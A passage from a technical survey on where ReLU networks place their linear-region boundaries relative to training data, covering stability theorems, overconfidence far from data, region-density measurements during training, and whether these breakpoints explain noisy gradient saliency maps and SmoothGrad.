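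Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, turned this condition into a limit on breakpoints. Their theorem covers networks with one input, one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. Let J₁, J₂ and so on be the gradient jumps at the breakpoints β₁, β₂ and so on within the data range. Then

g(β₁)·|J₁| + g(β₂)·|J₂| + … ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + R·E

where E is the root-mean-square training error and R is the largest distance of an input from zero, or 1 if that is larger. Apart from the error term, a learning rate of 0.4 limits the sum to 2, while a learning rate of 0.01 allows 99.5.

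The weight g depends on the training inputs and is largest near the middle of the data, falling to zero at the outermost points. For many inputs evenly spread between −1 and 1, the formula gives g ≈ 0.14 at x = 0 and g ≈ 0.00017 at x = 0.9. A gradient jump at 0 therefore counts as much toward the limit as a jump about 800 times larger at 0.9. The theorem does not limit jumps beyond the outermost training points.

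Qiao and colleagues also trained networks with 100 neurons on 30 noisy points between −0.5 and 0.5. With large learning rates, most breakpoints ended up outside that interval, one of them beyond x = −800. The theorem allows this result but does not imply it. A neuron whose breakpoint is outside the interval is either on for all the training data or off for all of it, so it adds the same slope, possibly zero, at every training input. A large learning rate can thus leave fewer gradient changes among realistic inputs while putting most breakpoints outside the data.

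No breakpoint in these experiments lay exactly on a training point, even with a learning rate of 0.01. Breakpoints could still cluster near the training points, but "on the training data" should not be taken to mean exactly on them. Another theorem by Qiao and colleagues covers evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise. It shows that gradient descent cannot settle on a function that bends to pass through all n points unless the learning rate is on the order of 1/n² or smaller.

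### Several inputs and neural shattering

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extended the limit to networks with several inputs, again for one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. For inputs spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the weight g behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2), where t is the distance between a neuron's boundary and the centre of the ball. At t = 1/2, this is 1/8 for one input and 1/4,096 for ten.

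In a ten-dimensional unit ball, about 65% of the volume lies within 0.1 of the surface, so most of the training points do too. A neuron's boundary near the surface cuts off a small cap containing few training points, and the number of caps that fit without overlapping grows exponentially with the dimension. Gradient descent can therefore satisfy the stability condition with neurons that have large weights but are on for only a few inputs each. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this "neural shattering" because the neurons' boundaries break the data into small pieces.

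They observed it in a network with 2,048 neurons and ten inputs, trained on 512 noisy examples. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was on for at most about 10% of the examples, and its weights stayed large. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, all neurons remained active and their weights stayed small. The mean squared error was about 1.1 in the first case and 0.055 in the second. The two runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

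The true function in this experiment was linear, so its gradient was the same everywhere. Any difference in the trained network's gradient between two inputs came from noise and the limited number of examples. The boundaries also ran among the training points. This is the clearest theoretical case for unhelpful gradient changes close to the data, although Liang, Qiao and colleagues measured neuron activity and prediction error, not saliency maps.

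Real images do not fill a ball uniformly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how the shape of the data affects shattering. It uses half-space depth, which is the smallest share of the data that any flat boundary through a point leaves on one side. Depth is large in the middle of a data cloud and near zero at its edge. A neuron whose boundary misses the deep region is either on or off throughout that region, so it adds only an affine function there. If the boundary enters the region, a substantial share of the data lies on each side, and the stability condition then limits the neuron's weights.

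When all the data lie on the surface of a sphere, every data point has a depth near zero and the deep region inside is empty. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues constructed networks that fit every data point on a sphere perfectly and still satisfy the stability condition. For data on a mixture of flat, low-dimensional balls, they proved a bound on the gap between training and test error that depends on the dimension of the balls, not the dimension of the input space. If photographs behave like such data, shattering should be weaker for them than for random points in pixel space. However, the theorem does not establish this, because photographs lie on a curved manifold and image classifiers have many layers.

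When the data are low-dimensional, part of each boundary's position also depends on the random initial weights. Plain gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, since the derivative of w·x with respect to w is x. If all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace through the origin, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. Training then determines where the boundary crosses the subspace, but the initial weights still affect how the boundary tilts outside it. The gradient jump is a multiple of the same weight vector, so it also contains the random part. Photographs fit this description only approximately, but this is one way an off-manifold step could meet boundaries that no training image influenced.

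### Boundaries that may or may not pass through training points

In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) reach a more orderly result under different assumptions. Their network has one hidden layer of infinite width. Training minimises squared error with weight decay on all weights and biases, adds random noise at every step, and continues until the distribution of neurons stops changing. They then let the noise shrink to zero. They do not prove that a unique limit exists, so their results describe every limit the trained networks can approach.

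In such a limit, the infinitely many neurons line up along finitely many directions, and the function bends along finitely many flat boundaries, called kink hyperplanes. There are at most 2P − 1 of these, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, counting the division that puts them all in one group. Ten points on a line allow ten divisions and hence at most 19 breakpoints. Ten points in general position in a plane allow 46 divisions and at most 91 kink lines. For images, the bound is too large to be informative. With 1,000 training images of 784 pixels each, the general formula gives about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

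The exact positions are known only for two opposite training inputs, x₁ and −x₁, with labels of equal size. The following table applies the result to a single input and lists the only places where breakpoints can occur.

| Training inputs | Labels | Possible breakpoints | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | equal | none | |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | opposite | −0.5 and 0.5 | on the training points |
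| −2 and 2 | equal | −0.5 and 0.5 | between the training points |
| −2 and 2 | opposite | −0.5 and 0.5 | between the training points |

The scale of the data matters because weight decay penalises weights and biases equally. For a given size of (w, b), the sum w·x₁ + b is largest when (w, b) points in the direction (x₁, 1). The neuron then switches where x₁·x = −1, which is at x = −0.5 when x₁ = 2. Multiplying all the inputs by a constant can therefore move the breakpoints from the training points into the gaps between them, even though it doesn't change the information in the data.

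With one input and any number of training points, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar find at most three breakpoints between neighbouring training points, counting any that lie on the points themselves. At most two lie at or beyond the outermost training points, and if there are two, they lie exactly on those points. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most breakpoints ended up outside the data. Weight decay probably explains part of the difference. A neuron that is off for all the training inputs receives no gradient from the loss, so without weight decay its breakpoint stays where it is. With weight decay, the neuron's weights shrink towards zero and the gradient jump at its breakpoint disappears.

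In simple networks, breakpoints plausibly occur both on and around the training data, but this is not a general law. Different training procedures put breakpoints near the training points, between them, at the edge of the data or mostly outside it. None of these theorems covers a deep image classifier.

### Why a ray ends in a single linear region

Far from the data, the structure of the network matters more than the training procedure. For an input x, the point αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin as the number α grows. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this ray eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves.

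The proof relies on each region being convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A region is convex because its activation pattern gives one linear inequality in the inputs for each neuron, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy them all. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it. With N neurons there are at most 2^N activation patterns, so the ray crosses only finitely many boundaries. After the last one, the gradient of every class score is constant along the ray.

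In a network with one hidden layer, neuron i switches along the ray at α = −bᵢ/(wᵢ·x), if that number is positive, and nowhere else. The ray therefore crosses at most one boundary per neuron. The distance from αx to the boundary of neuron i is

|α·(wᵢ·x) + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖

For almost every ray direction, this distance eventually grows in proportion to α, so an input far out can move a long way in any direction before its gradient changes. The transition density along the ray, averaged over longer and longer stretches, falls to zero.

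### Confidence far from the data

The constant gradient makes a classifier overconfident. In the last region, each class's score changes linearly with α, so the difference between the two highest scores usually grows without limit. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.1α, the softmax probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1α)), which is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every direction x, the probability of some class at the input αx approaches 100% as α grows. Their theorem requires that no two classes have the same score gradient within any linear region. They consider this a very weak condition for normally trained networks, but it can fail. A one-input classifier with scores tent(x) and 0 stays at 50% for every x above 2, because both scores are 0 there. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make probabilities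 more realistic, only delays the rise to 100%.

In the two-class example, the gradient of the leading class's probability p equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p(1 − p). As p approaches 1, a saliency map of the probability fades to blank, while a map of the score stays the same.

Both results depend on the architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded and so prevents the confidence from approaching 100%. With layer normalisation, the network is also no longer piecewise linear. Batch normalisation uses fixed scaling factors after training, so it does not bound the scores. Rashid and colleagues instead propose adding an extra class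 for unfamiliar inputs. Its score depends on the squares of the last hidden layer's activations, so it outgrows the other scores far from the data.

### Whether images get that far

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it assumes that inputs can grow without limit and pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. An image with a fully white pixel cannot go any farther along its ray, because multiplying the image by any number above 1 takes that pixel out of range.

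They tested what happens beyond the limit by scaling up images of uniform random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the images to the valid range and counted how many still had confidence above 95%. The last column of the table, calculated from the median factor, gives the share of pixel values that clipping sets to the maximum.

| Training data | Median scaling factor | Still above 95% after clipping | Values clipped to the maximum |
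|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 (same, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |

These factors show when the confidence becomes high, which can be long before or long after the ray crosses its last boundary. The clipped images are valid inputs, but in three of the four cases most of their values are at the maximum, so they resemble nearly white pictures more than distant points on a ray. High confidence on meaningless images does not require a distant input. Hein and colleagues searched for the worst change of at most 0.3 per pixel value and raised the average confidence on noise images to 100% for all four classifiers without leaving the valid range.

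Training against this problem reduced it but did not eliminate it. When Hein and colleagues also trained the networks to make low-confidence predictions on noise and inputs near it, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

An ordinary image can still lie beyond the last boundary on its ray from the origin. In a network without biases, scaling an image never changes the sign of a neuron's sum, so the ray crosses no boundaries and every image on it is in the final region. But a small step in another direction may cross a boundary. Boundaries are far away in every direction only for inputs much larger than normal pixel values, so this does not apply to realistic images.

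### A stable gradient without supporting data

Inputs such as incomes, prices or sensor readings have no upper limit, so they can lie far from the training data. For a 30-year-old in Sotoudeh and Thakur's loan example, the approval score's neuron is on whenever income exceeds $48,000, and the premium's neuron switches off at about $48,500. There are no breakpoints at higher incomes, so the gradient of the score is (−1.7, 1) at both $50,000 and $10 million.

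The second applicant's explanation would get a perfect result on a test that changes the inputs slightly and checks whether the explanation changes. It would also be faithful, since the gradient describes the network exactly over an enormous range. But if a network like this had learned only from people earning less than $100,000, its slope at $10 million would just continue the slope at the edge of the training data. There would be no training examples to show whether income and age still matter in the same way at that income.

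## Measurements on, near and away from the training data

The theorems about breakpoint positions mostly cover networks with one hidden layer, so researchers have to measure the positions in deep classifiers. They follow a path through the input space, or examine a small neighbourhood of one image, and count how many neurons switch on or off there. Most counts show these boundaries both near the training data and away from it. The counts differ on where boundaries are densest, partly because this changes during training.

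### The source of the claim about surrounding regions

Mehrpanah and colleagues write that transitions occur on the training data and in surrounding regions. For transitions on the training data, they cite *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018), which reports fewer transitions near the training data than away from it.

The proof that this statement supports treats an image as a curve of brightness along one direction, such as left to right, and replaces the network with a simpler function built from a single training image. This function has a kink wherever the brightness curves of the explained image and the training image cross, so the proof needs at least one crossing. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that random initial weights can also put sharp transitions at arbitrary places, so an image resembling the training data is very likely to have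 at least one.

A single transition is enough for this purpose. But two images having the same brightness at some position is a different event from a neuron switching, so counts of neuron switches support the assumption only by analogy.

### Three paths through the space of digit images

Novak and colleagues trained a network on MNIST 128 times and averaged the results. The network was fully connected, with 20 layers of 200 ReLU neurons and no biases, and it classified every training image correctly. They then moved the input around three kinds of closed path:

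- A random ellipse, whose two axes are vectors of random noise about as long as a training image. It almost certainly never comes near a real digit.
- An ellipse through three training images of different digits.
- An ellipse through three training images of the same digit, which should stay closer to realistic images.

The last two paths each pass through three training images. Halfway between the first and second images, the input is two thirds of the first plus two thirds of the second minus one third of the third. At each training image, the path moves in the direction of the difference between the other two, so a small step away from a picture of a 3 might add a faint 7 and subtract a faint 1. These paths therefore cover inputs between training images as well as inputs very close to a training image that no longer look quite natural.

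One of the two measures is the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every class probability with respect to every pixel, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding random noise with a small variance ε to each pixel produces an expected squared change of about ε‖J‖² in the probabilities. The Jacobian norm measures how steep the function is inside a linear region.

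The other measure is the number of transitions. Novak and colleagues recorded which neurons were on at 2²⁰ (about a million) evenly spaced points on the path and added up the changes between neighbouring points. This misses a neuron that switches twice between two points, but the gaps were small. The training images had length 28 after rescaling, so a random ellipse was roughly 176 units long and its points were less than 0.0002 apart.

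Both measures dropped near each of the three training images and rose between them, but stayed level along the random ellipses. They were also lower on paths through images of the same digit than on paths through images of different digits. Novak and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the last hidden layer's boundaries in a plane through three training images. The network had 15 layers and used ReLU6, a version of ReLU capped at 6. After training, the three images lay in areas with fewer boundaries than their surroundings.

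The experiment that Mehrpanah and colleagues cite found more transitions around the training data than on it. They are therefore right that transitions occur away from the training data, but their wording suggests that the training data is the obvious place to find transitions and its surroundings an additional one.

### Whether something else explains the drop

The drop in the Jacobian norm is weaker evidence than it looks, because Novak and colleagues differentiated the softmax probabilities rather than the raw scores. In an appendix, they show that the factor p(1 − p) from the two-class case also applies approximately with more classes, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the probability gradient can be 250 times smaller at a confidently classified training image than at an ambiguous input, even if the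 score gradients are equally large. The derivation assumes that the score gradients are about the same size everywhere, and the formula fitted 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images well. If the assumption held exactly for the MNIST networks too, softmax alone would account for the whole drop. Novak and colleagues used probabilities because the Jacobian norm of the raw scores predicted test performance less well.

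The transition count does not have this problem, since softmax acts after the last neuron and cannot switch any neuron on or off.

The missing biases could distort the count in another way, but the geometry of the path largely prevents it. Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so the boundaries are closer together near the origin. If the path came nearer to the origin between training images, it would cross more boundaries there for that reason alone. However, all the rescaled training images lie at the same distance from the origin, and when three of them are equally similar to one another, the ellipse through them is a circle whose points all lie at that distance too.

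The comparison between same-digit and different-digit paths is less secure. Images of the same digit are closer together, so the path through them is shorter. The transition count adds up the changes between successive points without dividing by the distance between them, so a shorter path has a lower count even if the boundaries are equally dense. If the plotted density is defined the same way, the difference in length could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of path, though it would not explain the dips along a single path.

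### The neighbourhood of an image during training

In studies that followed networks through training, the density of boundaries near the data both rose and fell. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 randomly selected inputs to the nearest boundary. During training on MNIST, the average distance first grew and then shrank. It was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons. The individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to the distance for any particular input. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found the same growth and shrinkage.

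Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained networks for much longer and found a further phase. They placed a small frame around an image by stepping a distance r forwards and backwards along 25 random orthogonal directions. They counted the neurons that were on at some corners of the frame and off at others, because the boundary of such a neuron must pass through the frame. The count is approximate for deeper layers because earlier layers distort the frame, but the distortion was small for small frames.

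In most experiments r was 0.005. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a step of this length in a random direction changes each value by about 0.00009, or about a fortieth of one brightness step if the values run from 0 to 1. Random directions also lead almost entirely off the data manifold, so the experiments measure boundaries that are extremely close to a real image but just off the manifold.

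Humayun and colleagues describe three phases:

1. The number of nearby boundaries falls soon after training begins. Some networks skip this phase, depending on their initial weights.
2. The number rises around both training and test images, generally until the network fits the training data. It may rise more around the training images.
3. The number falls again, and ends up lower around training images than around test images.

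To find where the boundaries went in the last phase, Humayun and colleagues computed their exact positions in a plane through three MNIST images. The boundaries had gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and had left large linear regions around the images. The paper calls this "region migration". The density of boundaries also fell around random points, so the boundaries had not simply spread into the rest of the input space.

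The movement came in the last phase of training, which began after about 10,000 steps in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. With 200 images per step, that is 2,000 passes through the training data. Novak and colleagues trained the network whose boundaries they pictured for 262,144 steps, so long training may have contributed to the sparse areas they saw around training images. If training stops during the second phase, the boundaries may instead be denser around training images than around test images.

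The fall in density coincided with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause a wrong prediction. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to classify such images correctly after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why boundaries first collect around the data and then move away. They saw similar phases in GELU networks, where they counted sign changes in the neurons' inputs. GELU bends most strongly near zero but has no kink, so the movement does not depend on kinks.

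None of these networks used batch normalisation, although many image classifiers, including standard ResNets, do. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average input during training, which pulls the neuron's boundary towards the middle of the data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, there were more boundaries around the images, the first fall in density disappeared and the last one weakened. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the density around the data kept rising, with no sign of migration.

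The classifiers whose saliency maps people usually examine are more like the ImageNet network than like a fully connected MNIST network. The finding that training images lie in sparse areas may not hold for these classifiers.

### Local complexity

Patel and Montúfar set out to explain the late fall in density with a measure they could analyse mathematically. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, they add random noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. They define the density at an input as the expected area of boundary inside a tiny ball around it, divided by the ball's volume. The local complexity is the average of this density over the data distribution. If the network has only one input variable, each boundary is a single point, so the density is the expected number of breakpoints per unit of length.

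They show that the local complexity is approximately a sum over neurons, where each neuron i contributes the average over the data of

‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρ(zᵢ(x))

Here zᵢ is the neuron's pre-activation, and ρ is the noise's bell curve, which peaks at zero. A neuron contributes only at inputs where it is close to switching on or off and can affect the output.

For the tent network, whose breakpoints are at 0, 1 and 2, noise with σ = 0.1 gives a density of about 4 breakpoints per unit length at x = 1 and almost zero at x = 0.5. The density at x = 0 is also about 4, although the gradient jump there is only half as large as at x = 1. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the local complexity is 1, because the noise moves each end breakpoint out of this range half the time, leaving an average of two breakpoints over a length of 2.

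Patel and Montúfar connect this density to steepness. They define the total variation, TV, as the average size of the input gradient over the data, and prove that

TV ≤ C/(L·c) × (local complexity + correction terms)

where L is the number of layers and c depends on the noise. C is the largest factor by which the part of the network after any hidden layer can magnify a change. If few boundaries lie near the data, the later layers magnify little and the correction terms are small, then the gradient must be small on average.

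Even when the bound holds, a network can be steep without nearby boundaries. For example, 10·max(0, x + 100) − 1000 has slope 10 and no breakpoint between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, its local complexity on that interval is practically zero, so the inequality holds only because the correction terms are large. A network can also have many boundaries near the data and still be almost flat, so the bound does not hold in reverse.

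Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights twice as large as usual. Late in training, the local complexity and the total variation both fell, and the network became more robust to adversarial examples. This agrees with Humayun and colleagues' results. But the two quantities do not always fall together, because C also changes during training. The total variation measures how large the gradient is rather than how much it differs between neighbouring inputs. When gradients are small, the differences between them are also small, but a saliency map that rescales each gradient to full brightness can still change completely.

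### Paths along generated faces

The straight lines and ellipses used in most experiments leave the data manifold almost immediately. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2023) compared a straight line with a path that stays close to the manifold. To build the path, they used StyleGAN, a generator that turns a vector of numbers into a picture of a painted face. They moved gradually from one vector to another to generate 100 smoothly changing faces, then joined each face to the next with a short straight line. The comparison line ran straight through pixel space between the first and last faces.

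The density of linear regions was significantly lower along the path of faces than along the straight line between its ends. This supports Novak and colleagues' finding on much larger and more varied images, but with two reservations. Tiwari and Konidaris trained the network on random labels, so it had to memorise the images and could not learn anything about faces in general. The path through 100 faces is also longer than the straight line, so its density would be lower even if both crossed the same number of boundaries.

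A smaller experiment used networks with 26 neurons, trained on data from a circle. The circle crossed about 26 regions throughout training. Placing it in a higher-dimensional space made little difference, so a higher input dimension does not by itself make a path along the data cross more boundaries.

### What a count leaves out

Counting transitions gives every boundary equal weight, whether the gradient hardly changes there or reverses. Novak and colleagues describe a better measure of curvature, which adds up the sizes of the gradient changes along a path, but they counted transitions instead, partly because computing the gradient at every point would have taken too long.

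Gamba and colleagues tested how much the simplification matters by comparing the number of regions with non-linearity, which they measured as the area between the network's graph and a straight line. They followed 1,024 closed paths, each through eight copies of a CIFAR-10 training image shifted by a few pixels. Along these paths, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and how they trained it. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the paths identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated.

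They also compared pairs of networks in which one should be more non-linear than the other. For instance, a network that has to memorise wrong labels needs a more complicated function. The table gives the percentage of paths on which each measure was higher for the first network named. VGG8 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks.

| Comparison | VGG8, non-linearity | VGG8, region density | ResNet18, non-linearity | ResNet18, region density |
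|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels vs. clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% noisy labels vs. clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No data augmentation vs. augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| Trained vs. untrained (clean labels, no augmentation) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

Memorising noisy labels made VGG8 more non-linear on essentially every path but gave it fewer regions. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, made ResNet18 smoother but gave it more regions on 97% of the paths. In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s of increasing width with 20% noisy labels. Region density rose with every increase in width, while non-linearity peaked at the width where the network could just fit all the labels and then fell. Neighbouring regions in the widest networks had become more alike.

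This weakens any argument that goes directly from the number of boundaries near an image to the quality of its saliency map. It does not affect the finding that boundaries exist near the data. The last row of the table shows that training usually increased their density around training images. A network can therefore have fewer boundaries near its training data than elsewhere, but more there than before training.

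The sum of gradient changes that Novak and colleagues described would be closer than the area measure to what a saliency map shows. The area measure can miss a fine zigzag.

### From a test image to its adversarial version

Sotoudeh and Thakur used their ExactLine algorithm to count the boundaries and measure the change in the gradient near test images. They wanted to test a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In its simplest form, this explanation implies that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region.

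The adversarial versions came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in the direction that increases the error. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and it tended to cross more of them per unit of length than a line in a random direction. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings per unit of length was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. The adversarial direction therefore had more crossings for most images, but usually by a modest factor.

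This fits with region migration. Humayun and colleagues found that region boundaries collect around the decision boundary, and an adversarial change has to move the image across the decision boundary.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested two training methods, PGD and DiffAI, and the reduction was greater with DiffAI. They leave open whether fewer boundaries make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer boundaries, or something else causes both.

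Many boundaries would matter little if the gradient barely changed across them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the line to its adversarial version. The difference, weighted by the length of each piece and averaged over all images, was more than 250%. If this is relative to the size of the original gradient, a complete reversal would give only 200%, so the gradients along the line must have been larger on average than the one at the image. A few images with gradients near zero could have raised the average considerably, and the figure applies to a direction chosen to change the prediction. Still, it shows that the boundaries near a test image can add up to a large change in the gradient.

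## Whether breakpoints explain noisy saliency maps

Plain gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. In 2017, *SmoothGrad* suggested that the kinks of ReLU networks could be the reason. The derivatives of a class score may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so that a map consists partly of "essentially meaningless local variations". The paper called this a conjecture. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

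1. An image lies close to many region boundaries.
2. The gradient changes a lot across these boundaries.
3. The changes do not reflect what the network relies on.
4. Averaging the changes away reveals what it does rely on.

The argument also needs to explain how breakpoints, which make the maps of neighbouring images differ, would produce speckle, which is variation between neighbouring pixels of one map. A linear classifier has no breakpoints, but if its weights look like random noise, so does its map for every image, because the map consists of those weights. And if all the neurons in a network respond to smooth patterns, a change to the image can cross many breakpoints without making the map speckled, because each crossing only adds or removes a multiple of a smooth pattern. Breakpoints are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for speckle. They could still be its main cause in practice,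 if a typical gradient is a stable pattern plus many jumps that differ from one image to the next.

### How close the boundaries are

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an image file can record has length 1/255, or about 0.004. Humayun and colleagues found boundaries at a distance of 0.005 from CIFAR-10 images, so some boundaries are about as close to an image as the nearest different image that a file can store.

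Larger networks also have more boundaries. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* counted the regions of fully connected networks along lines through the origin and a training example. Before training, the count nearly equaled the number of neurons.

The distance to the nearest boundary varies between images. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* reports relatively few regions within a small radius of the data points, and counts the points that have only one region around them. A nearby boundary matters only if the gradients on either side of it are clearly different.

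### How much the gradient changes

The best-known evidence for large changes comes from untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of randomly initialised ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Each network had one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk. Each breakpoint added one small random step, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise and was almost unrelated between neighbouring inputs, even though they were only 0.016 apart.

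Each path from input to output contributes the product of its weights to the gradient if all its neurons are on, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are independent and have mean zero, different paths' contributions are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the neurons in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Only half of the neurons that are on for one input are then on for the other, so every layer halves the share of common paths. After L layers, the correlation is 1/2ᴸ.

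ResNets keep much more of the correlation because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output. In the table, β scales the layer's own contribution before the addition.

| Untrained network | Correlation with L layers | At L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| ResNet without batch normalisation | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ResNet with batch normalisation, β = 1 | falls like 1/√L | 0.1 |
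| ResNet with batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | falls like 1/√L | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, and they leave open how it affects training. Their theorem also compares two inputs that share few active neurons, such as two unrelated photographs, rather than an image and a slightly altered copy. Counting paths in the same way covers that case too. If a fraction p of the neurons active for the image are also active for the copy, and both have the same number of active neurons, the correlation between the two gradients after L layers is pᴸ. With p = 0.99, this is 0.82 after 20 layers and 0.61 after 50. In a deep plain network, switching 1% of the active neurons in each layer would therefore change the gradient considerably but leave it recognisable.

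For trained networks, *SmoothGrad* gives one plot, which shows the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel as the image moves along a line to a copy with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each value. The derivatives changed substantially relative to the largest entry of the gradient, although the two ends of the line look identical and the network classified every image between them correctly. The line was not especially short, since in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels such noise has length 3.9, about a thousand times the smallest change that a file can record.

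Sotoudeh and Thakur also found a large gradient change, averaging more than 250%, but they moved the image in an adversarial direction. By contrast, Gamba and colleagues found that neighbouring regions become more alike in very wide networks. There is good evidence that gradients can change greatly when an image changes too little to see, but the change probably adds up over many breakpoint crossings, and its size depends on the architecture.

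### Whether the network relies on the noise

*SmoothGrad* treats the fluctuations as meaningless because the derivatives change even though the picture looks the same and the predicted label doesn't change. But two pictures that look alike to people may differ for the network, as in adversarial examples, where an invisible change can reverse the prediction. The paper acknowledges that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case the noisy map would describe that decision accurately.

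In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested that possibility. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of 10 by 10 random pixels and trained a convolutional network on these images. Its test accuracy did not change significantly. The patch was useless for telling the classes apart, but the saliency maps were not zero there. They conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, but add that some noise may not correspond to irrelevant features.

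The conclusion is too strong. A non-zero gradient on the patch correctly shows that changing those pixels would change the score. The experiment shows that the network responds to pixels that are useless for the task, not that the map is wrong.

More importantly, Kim and colleagues write that they used the same patch for all images when they repeated the experiment. If they also did so the first time, the patch pixels never varied during training, so nothing in training would have pushed the network to suppress its response to changes in them.

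The disagreement is therefore largely about what "relies on" means. If a network relies on every pixel whose small change would alter the score, the gradient is right by definition and there is no noise to remove. Critics of noisy maps usually mean that the network relies only on what it needs to classify realistic images. The gradient doesn't measure this, because a pixel can have a large derivative without being needed.

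### What averaging does

SmoothGrad, the method that the paper introduced, adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n)·(∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ))

Each ε adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The paper recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

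As n grows, the average approaches the expected gradient E[∇f(x + ε)]. A ReLU network is continuous and its slope is bounded, so the order of the two operations does not matter:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x)

Here f_σ(x) is the average output over all noisy copies of x, which is f blurred with a Gaussian. As the number of copies grows, SmoothGrad therefore converges to the gradient of f_σ rather than that of the network f. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) also describes SmoothGrad maps as gradients of randomly smoothed models.

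The ramp r(x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 1 and x = 1.1, shows how much the two can differ. Its blurred slope at x is 10 times the probability that x + ε lies between 1 and 1.1.

| σ | Slope at 0.99 | Slope at 1.01 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no blur) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
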